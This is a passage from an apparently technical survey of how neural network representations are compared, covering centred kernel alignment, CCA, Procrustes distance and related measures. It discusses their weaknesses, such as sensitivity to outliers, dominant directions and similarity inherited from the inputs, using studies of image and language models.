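Common descent is fairly easy to rule out when two models have matrices of the same shape, because comparing their weights directly almost always reveals it. This check would be useful for Garbers and Oh's eleven GPT-2 models, whose similar spectra might be partly inherited. A shared recipe is harder to rule out. Chen and colleagues compared models from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations of Alibaba's series that differ in architecture and training data. Pairs with one model from each generation had an average Trace score of 0.479, compared with 0.311 for unrelated models and 0.650 for models from the same series. This is weak evidence, since there were only four such pairs and their scores ranged from 0.310 to 0.588, but it is what one would expect if Trace partly measured how much of a recipe two models share.

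Many developers also borrow from each other, using similar layer designs, optimisers, weight decay and web text, and any of these could affect how matrix sizes change with depth. A spectral similarity between two models may therefore come from their recipe or their ancestry, rather than from both models independently learning the same feature. To separate these explanations, one could train two copies of the same design from different random weights, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with its tokens shuffled. If their spectra still matched, the similarity could not come from anything the models had learned about grammar or meaning.

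## Centred kernel alignment and the comparison of image models

Separately trained networks have unrelated coordinates, so most evidence about whether they reach similar solutions comes from their activations. Researchers developed many of these comparisons on image classifiers, which can be small enough to train many times. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) became the usual measure after a 2019 test on such classifiers.

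### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so each unit in its early layers responds only to a small patch. Because the copies share a design, layer 4 of one copy should resemble layer 4 of another more than it resembles that copy's other layers. The test counts how often a similarity measure identifies the matching layer. The test excludes the output layer, which leaves nine candidates, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

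Most of the rival measures were versions of canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of each layer's coordinates such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. SVCCA first discards the directions in which the activations vary least, and PWCCA takes a weighted average of the correlations. Linear regression predicts one layer's activations from the other's and reports the share of variance explained.

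Kornblith and colleagues also ran the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, each with 12 attention and feed-forward sublayers. The table shows the percentage of layers matched correctly. The transformer figures are for activations in the residual stream.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA | 99.1 | 98.1 |
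| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| SVCCA (squared correlations) | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| CCA (squared correlations) | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| CCA (plain correlations) | 1.4 | 90.9 |

RBF CKA replaces the inner product of two activations with a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A setting controls how fast it falls, here 0.4 times the median distance. When this was 0.2 times the median instead, accuracy dropped to 80.6% on the convolutional networks and 76.2% on the transformers.

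For convolutional networks, CKA's accuracy was nearly perfect, while most versions of CCA did no better than guessing. Without division by the size of each Gram matrix, the accuracy of linear CKA fell to 22.2%, presumably because layers with large activations then seem similar to everything.

The transformer results give much less reason to prefer linear CKA, which came second to last in the residual stream. Kornblith and colleagues recorded activations at four points in a sublayer, and linear CKA beat CCA at only one of them. A likely reason is that the residual stream carries the same high-variance directions through many layers, and linear CKA gives those directions the most weight. Studies of language models that cite this test in support of linear CKA therefore rely mainly on its results for small image classifiers.

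The test also checks only how a measure ranks layers. A measure can pass even if the right layer scores 0.3 and all the others score 0.2, so passing does not show what score counts as high.

### What CKA ignores, and why

Replacing the activations X with XA turns the Gram matrix XXᵀ into XAAᵀXᵀ. If A is a rotation, reflection or uniform rescaling, AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. The scale factor cancels in the CKA score, so the score does not change. Other invertible maps usually change the score.

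CCA ignores all invertible linear maps, which makes it useless when the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Suppose a network represents a cat, a dog and a lorry by three vectors in three dimensions, none of which is a weighted sum of the other two. An invertible linear map can send these vectors to any other three that meet the same condition. If the dog's vector is close to the cat's, some map moves it close to the lorry's instead. A measure that ignores all such maps has to give both arrangements the same score.

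More images would solve that problem, but Kornblith and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on the number of images. The relative scale of different directions affects training, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks with different random starts also develop similar high-variance directions, and a measure that ignores scale would discard this agreement. Rotation, unlike scale, can be ignored, because plain gradient descent is equally likely to produce any rotated version of a solution if the distribution of random starting weights has no preferred direction.

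### The spectral form

CKA can be rewritten to show how much each direction contributes. A layer's principal directions are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much the centred activations vary along them. Every input has a coordinate along each direction. For direction i, let uᵢ be the list of these coordinates, one per input, rescaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the sum of their squares before rescaling. λᵢ is proportional to the variance along the direction. The Gram matrix is then

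XXᵀ = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …

The other layer's Gram matrix has the same form, with lists wⱼ and sums of squares μⱼ. Multiplying uᵢuᵢᵀ and wⱼwⱼᵀ entry by entry and adding up the products gives (uᵢ · wⱼ)². The size of XXᵀ is the square root of λ₁² + λ₂² + …, because the lists are perpendicular to one another. Therefore

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · wⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

CKA weights each pair of directions in proportion to the product of their variances. The variances can replace λ in the formula because the constant that relates the two cancels.

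Suppose two models share one direction of variance 100, meaning that each input has the same coordinate along it in both. Each model also has 50 directions of variance 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other. The numerator is 100 × 100 = 10,000. Each square root in the denominator is √(100² + 50 × 1²) = √10,050, so CKA is 10,000 / 10,050 ≈ 0.995, even though 50 of each model's 51 directions, with a third of its variance, have no counterpart in the other model.

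If the models share all 51 directions but the second gives every direction a variance of 1, the numerator is 100 × 1 + 50 × (1 × 1) = 150. The denominator is √10,050 × √51, or about 716, so CKA is 0.21. Yet the two models contain the same information, and multiplying one coordinate of the second by ten would turn it into the first.

| Example | CKA | CCA (squared correlations) | Linear regression |
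|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strong direction shared | 0.995 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| All directions shared, with different variances | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |

CCA measures the share of directions that match, regression measures the share of one model's variance that can be predicted from the other, and CKA measures how similarly the two models arrange the inputs overall.

In real networks, the agreement is concentrated in a few directions. Kornblith and colleagues compared two of their CIFAR-10 networks and found that the Gram matrices were similar only along the directions with the largest variance. In the last layer before the output, these were about ten of the 64 directions. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so much of the similarity there may reflect the labels that both networks learned to predict.

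### Block structure in wide and deep networks

Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to compare layers within one network. When they made a network about eight times deeper, more than half of its layers became very similar to the last one, and its accuracy fell below that of the shallower versions. Classifiers trained on each layer's activations stopped getting more accurate less than halfway through the network.

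Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found a related pattern in networks that still performed well. They trained ResNets, convolutional networks whose blocks add their output to their input, much as a transformer does in its residual stream. They computed CKA between every pair of layers, with an estimator that corrects for small batches. In wide or deep ResNets, a long run of consecutive layers had nearly identical scores, which appeared as a bright square on the heat map. They called this the block structure. It also appeared in networks without skip connections, and in smaller networks trained on less data, so the cause is a network's size relative to its training set.

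Inside the block, the first principal direction accounted for most of the variance and stayed the same from layer to layer. Removing it from the activations nearly eliminated the block. This agrees with the spectral form of CKA, which is close to (u₁ · w₁)² when one direction dominates both layers. The layers in the block still transformed their inputs but contributed little to classification, and deleting some of them barely reduced accuracy.

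Layers outside the block resembled layers at about the same proportional depth in other networks, even when the networks differed in width and depth. This is early support for comparing layers at matched depths. But the layers inside the block were highly dissimilar between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

Two years later, the same three researchers traced the block to a small number of images. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), they measured where each test image lay along the dominant direction. Most images had values close to zero, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one ResNet-164, these dominant images all had blue backgrounds, and in another, with different starting weights, they had white ones. Plain blue images produced even larger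 activations in the first network, while plain white ones did not.

Removing the most dominant 10% of images made the block disappear in all three networks tested. In one of them, removing 1% was enough. A few images can have this effect if their activations are much longer than the others. For example, if 10 images out of 1,000 have activations 50 times as long as the rest, they account for 25,000 of 25,990 units of squared length, or 96%.

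Two networks can have a CKA score near zero even if they represent most images similarly. If each has a different dominant direction of variance 100, but they share 50 directions of variance 1, CKA is 50/10,050, or about 0.005. The dominant direction might respond to blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in the other. Someone could also deliberately manipulate CKA through a few inputs.

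Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the first principal direction held more than 20% of a layer's variance. This removed the block without reducing accuracy, and made separately trained networks more similar. They used large networks and small datasets, and leave open whether language models behave the same way. However, it is easy to check for dominant inputs by looking at the lengths of the activations and recomputing CKA without the longest ones.

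### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) used CKA to compare several vision transformers and ResNets, which are convolutional networks. Most of the models were trained on JFT-300M, Google's collection of about 300 million images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It usually has an extra classification token, whose final vector it uses to predict the label. Unlike a convolutional layer, an attention head can combine information from distant patches even in the first layer.

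They scored every layer of one model against every layer of the other. The layers matched in order, but at different depths:

| ResNet layers | Most similar vision transformer layers |
|---|---|
| Lower half | About the lowest quarter |
| Upper half | About the next third |
| None | The remaining layers, up to the output |

Comparing layers at matched depths would have missed this. It would pair the middle of the ResNet with the middle of the transformer, although the best match is only about a quarter of the way up the transformer. It would also pair the ResNet's last layers with transformer layers that resemble nothing in the ResNet. Raghu and colleagues think those top layers are different because they mainly process the classification token. In their survey, Lu and colleagues summarise the study as showing that early layers diverge and later ones converge, but the claim about later layers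 is contradicted by how different the transformer's top layers are.

Some of the difference in the early layers comes from the distance over which attention heads collect information. Raghu and colleagues sorted the heads in the transformer's first block by their average distance. The heads with the shortest distances were the most similar to the ResNet's lower layers, and similarity fell steadily as the distance grew. Large transformers trained only on the much smaller ImageNet did not develop short-range heads in their early layers and performed much worse. A vision transformer can thus learn the local processing that is built into a convolutional network if it has enough data.

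Within a single vision transformer, CKA was high even between early and late layers, whereas a ResNet's layers fell into distinct stages. Raghu and colleagues attribute this to the skip connections. For each block, they divided the length of the vector the skip connection carries past it by the length of the block's output. This ratio was much higher in the vision transformers than in the ResNet. It was highest for the classification token in the first half of the transformer and for the image patches in the second half.

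They then trained transformers with the skip connections missing from one block. The layers before that block were not very similar to those after it, and accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. This is good evidence that skip connections cause the high similarity, since the researchers changed the connections directly.

It also means that transformer layers with similar representations can perform different computations. Suppose a block's output is half as long as the vector it receives, lies in perpendicular directions, and arranges the inputs in an unrelated way. If both parts have spectra of the same shape, the Gram matrix of the addition is a quarter of the size of the original, because Gram matrices grow with the square of length. CKA between the layers before and after the block is then 1/√(1 + 1/16), or 0.97, even though everything the block added is new.

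Skip connections cannot explain a high score between two separately trained models, because none run from one model to the other. But they do make it harder to tell which layers correspond. If layers 10 to 20 of one model have nearly the same representations, a layer of another model will match all of them about equally well, so it means little which one scores highest.

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) compares layer 8 of a 12-layer vision transformer after the first pass through the training data with every layer at later stages, up to 120 passes. CKA followed the general trend, but its single score did not show that individual features from layer 8 changed in quite different ways.

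### The effect of the training objective

Later work showed that what a model learns to predict also affects its similarity to others, especially near the output. Kornblith and colleagues had already found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, had similar early layers but different late ones. According to Lu and colleagues, Grigg and colleagues (2021) compared training with and without labels and found that the middle layers were very similar but the final layers diverged. Shekhar and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained without labels on the same objective tend to be more similar even if their architectures differ.

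*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compared four large models with different objectives. The transformer ViT and the convolutional network ConvNeXt learned to classify labelled images. DINOv2 learned without labels, and iGPT learned to predict the next pixel, much as a language model predicts the next token.

Instead of CKA, they used a measure based on nearest neighbours called information imbalance. For each image, one finds its nearest neighbour in layer A and looks up how that neighbour ranks by distance in layer B:

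imbalance(A → B) = (2/N) · average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A

N is the number of images. With 10,000 images and an average rank of 1,000, the imbalance is 0.2. A score near 0 means A predicts the neighbours in B very well, and a score near 1 means it does no better than chance. Unlike CKA, the measure can differ between the two directions, so it can show that one layer contains information the other lacks.

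Layers at similar relative depths generally predicted each other best. This supports comparing layers at matched depths more than the results of Raghu and colleagues do. iGPT was a clear exception, since all its layers were much alike and were closest to the early layers of the other models. DINOv2's late layers predicted ViT and iGPT better than those models predicted them. For example, an early iGPT layer predicted layer 35 of DINOv2 with an imbalance of 0.92, while a late DINOv2 layer predicted iGPT's layers with an imbalance of 0.6 or lower.

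To find out what the layers had in common, Mahaut and Baroni grouped images by edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared a group with it, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. In the late layers, this share fell considerably in the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. A classifier can discard the colour of the lawn behind a dog, whereas predicting pixels requires it. The early layers may therefore be similar because they reflect simple properties of the images, and the late layers may differ because of what each model has to predict.

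### What 162 vision models share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked which parts of the similarity between models recur. They used 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, and 22,248 photographs of objects in 1,854 categories. Their method has four steps:

1. Take each model's activations in the last layer before the output and compute the similarity of every pair of images, as in RBF CKA.
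2. Approximate this table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every image a score of zero or more, and two images are similar if they score highly on the same dimensions.
3. Match the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with those of another, and compute the squared cosine similarity of each matched pair.
4. Average the results for each dimension over all the other models, and correct for the similarity that remains when the images are shuffled.

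The result is a universality score for each of 8,100 dimensions, where 0 is the chance baseline and 1 means that every other model has the same dimension. The models' coordinates don't need to be aligned, because each dimension is a list of scores for the same images.

The highest score was 0.54 and the median was 0.22. Repeated decompositions of the same model agreed only to about 0.84, which sets the practical maximum, so the most widely shared dimensions reached 64% of it. Untrained networks scored close to zero. The models therefore share more than chance or architecture would produce, but most of their dimensions recur only weakly.

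The shared dimensions were also easier to understand. Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 highest-scoring images for each of 1,059 dimensions and asked what the images had in common. Raters found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% had to do with the type of object, such as animals or food, sometimes together with its appearance.

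However, universal dimensions did not contribute more to a model's similarity table than the others. The correlation between a dimension's universality and the loss of fit when that dimension was removed was only 0.01. An overall score such as CKA depends on both shared and unshared dimensions, so it can't show whether two models' similarity comes from dimensions such as animals and food or from ones that no rater could name.

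Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. Their evidence partly supports this. Among 64 models trained to classify the same ImageNet images, architecture had no significant effect, and neither model size nor accuracy predicted universality across larger sets. But several comparisons were too small to rule out sizeable effects. Even in the group of 64, the confidence interval for the share of variation explained by architecture runs from 0 to 29%.

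Other results suggest that the task and the training data do matter. In 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, the type of task explained about 60% of the variation in universality, and networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest. All 23 scored well below the median for the full set. In a separate comparison, a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while models trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Many of the 162 models learned to recognise everyday objects, so part of what they share may come from that task.

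Mahner and colleagues prefer the explanation that universal dimensions reflect the visual world itself. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in the part of a macaque's brain that responds to objects (correlation 0.74) and which of three images people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). These correlations are strong but don't distinguish between the two explanations, because people and macaques also need to recognise objects.

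The dimensions may also not be learned features in the full sense, since nobody tested whether changing a model's activations along them changes its output. The method can't recover features that a model stores in overlapping directions, so some of the dimensions that looked meaningless to raters may be mixtures of meaningful features. Those features could be more widely shared than the mixtures.

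## How far a similarity score can move while the model stays the same

People compare activations mainly because they expect layers with high similarity scores to function similarly. To test this, some researchers damaged a layer and checked whether its score fell, while others changed the score and checked whether the network still worked. CKA did badly in several of these tests, although some of the changed scores reflect real changes inside the networks rather than a fault in the measure.

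### Comparing the measures with accuracy

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argue that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore the rest. They tested linear CKA, PWCCA (the weighted version of CCA) and the orthogonal Procrustes distance. To get the Procrustes distance, one centres both sets of activations, scales each to a total size of 1, and finds the rotation or reflection R that brings them closest together:

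distance = min ‖Y − XR‖² = 2 − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …)

Here s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of XᵀY. Their sum lies between 0 and 1 and can be used as a Procrustes similarity score.

In one test, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. Along the way, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input, to tell positive from negative sentences. They noted when each measure's distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded its distance between BERT models with different random starting weights.

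| Measure | Components deleted by that point | Probe accuracy (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

When only about 23 of the 768 components in a BERT model's last layer are kept, the reduced layer has the same CKA similarity to the original layer as the last layer of a separately trained BERT does.

PWCCA has the opposite weakness. In a comparison of two BERT models, it rated layer 7 of the first as less similar to layer 7 of the second than to every other layer of the first. CKA rated layer 7 of the first as more similar to layer 7 of the second than to layers 4 and 10 of the first.

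For a more systematic comparison, Ding and colleagues collected many versions of a layer and took the most accurate as a reference. They measured how far each of the other versions was from the reference and how much its accuracy differed. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the two.

| What varied between versions | Accuracy | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
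| Starting weights and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Model, misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model, antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model, numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA did best when the layer varied and clearly worst when components were missing. Procrustes was never far behind the best measure, but its overall advantage was small. It averaged 0.58 on the language tests, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. On image networks, CKA and Procrustes performed almost equally well.

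Only the last three rows concern the models' own behaviour rather than what a probe can extract, and all their correlations are below 0.6. The misleading pairs are sentences such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which contain the same words but do not imply each other. Accuracy on them ranged from 0 to nearly 60% across 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT that did about equally well on ordinary pairs. The activations came only from ordinary pairs, so even a correlation of 0.46 means that CKA scores reflect something about behaviour on unfamiliar text.

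### A few components can decide the score

Ding and colleagues explain why CKA is insensitive to deletion by considering two layers with the same singular vectors but different singular values. In this case, the Procrustes distance sums the squared differences between corresponding singular values. CKA instead multiplies their squares, so the largest singular values dominate the score.

The layer in the earlier example has one direction of variance 100 and 50 directions of variance 1. Deleting the 50 weak directions leaves CKA with the original layer at 0.998 but lowers Procrustes similarity to 10/√150, or 0.82.

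Something similar happens in language models. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) computed CKA between each layer of the Llama 2 chat models and its neighbours, using the last token's activation. It also used CCA to measure how much the space spanned by the top three principal components changed between the same layers. Across layers, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.95 in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset. In the 7B model the paper examined closely, the top component was almost constant from layer to layer, so most of the movement in CKA came from the second and third.

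Liu and colleagues chose to use three components partly after seeing the results. The exception was the 7B model on the Alpaca instructions, where the correlation was 0.41, and there they switched to the top four components, which gave 0.79. They also compared layers within one model, so other components might matter more when comparing different models.

A score that depends on three components can still be related to a model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five chat and instruction models, replaced groups of fine-tuned layers with the original ones, and measured how much the loss rose. The loss tended to rise more when the restored layers had lower CKA with their neighbours, with correlations from −0.51 to −0.97. But for the base version of Llama 2 7B, the correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.15, so the relation does not hold for every model.

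### Moving a single input, or half of them

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to CKA when some of the inputs move. They start with centred activations, copy them, and shift some of the points in the copy by a distance c along one direction v. As c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) · √D

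Here ρ is the share of points that don't move, and m is their average activation in the original. The participation ratio D is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. It is another way to count the directions with substantial variance.

The shift creates one direction with very large variance, which separates the moved points from the others. The final CKA score depends only on how strongly the original layer separated the same two groups. If half the points move, the squared length of m is 1% of the average squared length, and D is 25, the final score is 1 × 0.01 × √25 = 0.05.

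A single outlier can bring CKA close to zero. If D is again 25 and one of 10,000 activations, originally of typical length, moves far from the rest, CKA falls towards 0.0005 even though the other 9,999 activations stay the same.

A shift like this doesn't affect the output if the next layer's weight vectors are all perpendicular to v, because that layer then computes the same result. This argument doesn't directly apply to a transformer's residual stream, because the normalisation step before each block rescales the whole vector. A very large shift along v would therefore shrink everything else that the block receives.

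Davari and colleagues also shifted the activations of one image class in a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They did this in the last layer before the output, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to 0, yet a single linear classifier still classified both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations of a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only when they were moved very far. On an artificial dataset, RBF CKA also fell below 0.2, except at a setting so local that the measure is much less informative in other tests.

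### Training a network towards a chosen score

Training can move the points, so nobody has to do it by hand. Davari and colleagues continued to train the CIFAR-10 network to keep its outputs close to the original ones while bringing the CKA scores between its layers to chosen values.

| Target | Accuracy after training on linear CKA | Accuracy after training on RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
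| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Researchers have produced heat maps of layer similarity that resemble a Christmas tree and a carrot, from networks that were at least 85.3% accurate. With the same method, they removed the block structure from wide ResNets' heat maps and made them nearly identical to a narrow ResNet's. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points.

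These networks have new weights, and some of their predictions may have changed even though their accuracy is similar, so some of the new scores could reflect a real reorganisation. But in the network with high similarity between all layers, training had moved a group of images from one class far away from the rest. Images displaced in several layers at once can keep CKA between those layers high, so the high scores apparently came from the weakness described in the theorem, even though training was not explicitly set up to exploit it.

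Yunis used CKA as a training penalty to make the members of an ensemble learn different features. Each new model was trained to predict well while keeping its CKA with earlier models low. For small transformers trained on simple stories, the penalty lowered CKA but did not improve the ensemble. On Simple English Wikipedia, the ensemble's cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) was 7.69 with the penalty and 7.68 without it, and four variants of the method did no better.

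To find out why, Yunis compared the models' gradients, which show how a layer's activations should change to reduce the error on each text. CKA between the gradients stayed high, and Yunis concludes that the models had learned to satisfy the penalty without changing their predictions.

Similar gradients are only indirect evidence that two models make similar predictions. The gradient at the output is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, which is the same for both models. Their gradients can therefore be similar even where their predictions differ, especially when both give the right token a low probability. Comparing the predicted probabilities directly would show whether the predictions are similar.

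In image classifiers, the same penalty also lowered CKA between the gradients. The ensemble's activations became more useful for a new task, with probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 rising from 29.8% to 35.7%. Lower CKA can therefore accompany a real difference in learned features, but it does not guarantee one.

### Equal functions with different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed how much a hidden layer can vary while the network's function stays fixed. They used two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x, because every set of weights that solves a task can be described exactly. Many solutions come from inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers. Others exist because the hidden layer can represent input directions that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights cancel them.

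Together these freedoms allow almost any arrangement of the inputs. In one solution, Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while the outputs stayed correct. In a ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits, they arranged the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

A similarity score can also stay the same while the model changes. Changing only W₂ gives a different function but leaves the hidden layer exactly the same, so the CKA between the old and new hidden layers is 1.

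Predicting one hidden layer from another by linear regression is also an unreliable test of whether two networks compute the same function. In simulations, the result depended mainly on how much irrelevant input the layers carried. A layer with only task-relevant directions was a poor predictor of one that also carried irrelevant input, even when both networks computed the same function.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that CKA can come arbitrarily close to zero even when one layer is an exact linear transformation of the other. For example, suppose a layer has 4,096 directions of equal variance, and a copy of it is identical except that one direction is multiplied by a constant. As the constant grows, CKA between the layer and its copy approaches 1/√4,096, or about 0.016.

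Duplicate neurons have a similar effect. If one layer has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and another layer has 100 copies of the first neuron and one copy of the second, the CKA between the layers is 0.71. The next layer can undo the duplication by giving each copy a hundredth of the original weight.

High scores are more informative. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that a near-perfect CKA guarantees a good Procrustes fit, after allowing for overall scale. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) derives a related bound on scores such as CKA, based on how well a linear map can align two sets of activations. However, the CKA has to be very close to 1 for the guarantee to be useful. In the deletion example, a CKA of 0.998 went with a Procrustes similarity of only 0.82.

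### Similarity inherited from the inputs

A high score can also come from similarities among the inputs rather than from training. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels will usually produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, including a random one. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, using the first layer of ResNets and 20 CIFAR-10 images. Two networks that they had scrambled with random noise had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a network trained on ImageNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

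Their correction subtracts the part of each Gram matrix K that the inputs' own Gram matrix K₀ can predict:

corrected K = K − aK₀

The number a makes the remainder as small as possible. Suppose three pairs of images have input similarities of 2, 1 and 0, and a layer gives them similarities of 5, 1 and 1. Then a = (2 × 5 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1) / (2² + 1² + 0²) = 2.2, and the remainders are 0.6, −1.2 and 1. The third pair is more similar in the layer than its input similarity predicts, and the second is less similar. Cui and colleagues then remove any negative eigenvalues, so that the result is a valid Gram matrix again, and compute CKA as usual. The score fell to 0.43 for the random networks and to 0.72 for the related networks.

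The correction helps most when the inputs come from several sources. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and compared each version with the original on text in its own language. They expected more change for languages that differ more from English, the model's main training language. The rank correlation between CKA and a language's similarity to English was −0.23 without the correction and 0.72 with it. But when they compared image classifiers, the correction raised the correlation between CKA and differences in accuracy on distorted images only from 0.139 to 0.145.

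Ordinary CKA remains meaningful for networks compared on a single dataset. Two networks that preserve the structure of their inputs do arrange those inputs alike, so the similarity they inherit from the inputs is real, but it is an error to credit training with it. A shuffled baseline does not remove the problem, because shuffling also destroys the inherited structure.

The method assumes that the inputs' similarity adds to the network's contribution, which is less plausible in deep layers. Applying it to different language model families also requires a choice of K₀. For images, K₀ can be computed from pixels, but token IDs have no meaningful inner product and each model has its own embeddings. Researchers would have to pick a neutral description of the texts, such as word counts, and the corrected score would depend on that choice.

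### Constructed cases and trained models

Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA, and note that many applications may never encounter the transformations they describe. Ordinary training doesn't arrange activations into arbitrary shapes, and Braun and colleagues offer a reason. When small random errors affect the weights, the hidden activations multiply the noise in the output weights W₂, and W₂ multiplies the noise in the input weights W₁. The solutions most robust to this noise keep both the hidden activations and W₂ small, and in those solutions the training data fully determine how the hidden layer arranges the inputs. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not determine this arrangement.

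Weight decay also favours small weights, so it may push real networks in the same direction. In the digit experiments, ReLU networks trained from small starting weights arranged the images by class. Adding superfluous or rescaled neurons left the networks' outputs unchanged but made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights. The exact result covers only two-layer linear networks. Even there, minimising the size of the weights can lead to a different arrangement from minimising the size of the activations and output weights.

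Yamins and Nayebi give a more general argument for convergence, which is that hard tasks leave few solutions. They prove that if two networks have no redundant units and their final layers match up to a linear map, their earlier layers must match too, apart from rare exceptions. For transformers, the result covers linear agreement between residual streams but not agreement between their individual coordinates. But large trained networks may well contain redundant units, and linear agreement does not guarantee high CKA.

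Some of these problem cases also arise in ordinary training. Blue and white images came to dominate the representations in large ResNets this way, with much the same effect as Davari and colleagues' outliers. Davari and colleagues urge particular caution when outsiders don't know how a model was trained, as is the case for many published language models.

They recommend using several measures together. The table shows three changes to the layer with one direction of variance 100 and 50 of variance 1, and how similar each changed copy is to the original. The regression column shows how much of the original's variance a linear map can recover from the changed copy.

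| Change | CKA | Procrustes similarity | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 50 weak directions | 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Give all 51 directions the same variance | 0.21 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Move one of 10,000 typical inputs very far along an unused direction | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |

An extreme outlier distorts Procrustes, the most consistent measure in Ding and colleagues' tests, almost as much as it distorts CKA. The regression shows that the information is still there. But similarity inherited from the inputs can raise all three scores, and detecting it requires a comparison with untrained networks or a correction like Cui and colleagues'.

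Conclusions about which layers correspond are the most reliable, at least between networks with the same design and training data, because CKA tracked differences between layers well in Ding and colleagues' tests. Conclusions from a single high score need more evidence. Suppose two language models have a CKA of 0.9 at some pair of layers, untrained copies have 0.4 on the same texts, and removing the inputs with the longest activation vectors hardly changes either number. It is then reasonable to conclude that training led both models to arrange these texts similarly along their strongest directions. Finding out whether the models also share weaker features, or use any shared features in the same way, requires other tests, such as swapping activations between them.

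A CKA of 0.2 is weak evidence that two layers contain different information, since one stretched direction or a few extreme inputs could lower the score that far even if the information is the same. Before calling the layers different, researchers should at least fit a linear map from each layer to the other on some texts and check that both maps fail to predict the other layer on new texts.

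## Removing chance similarity from claims that models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues used similarity scores to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, their proposal that neural networks become more similar as they improve, whatever their training data. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity measures give wider and deeper models higher scores by chance alone, and that correcting for this removes part of the evidence for the hypothesis.

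### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

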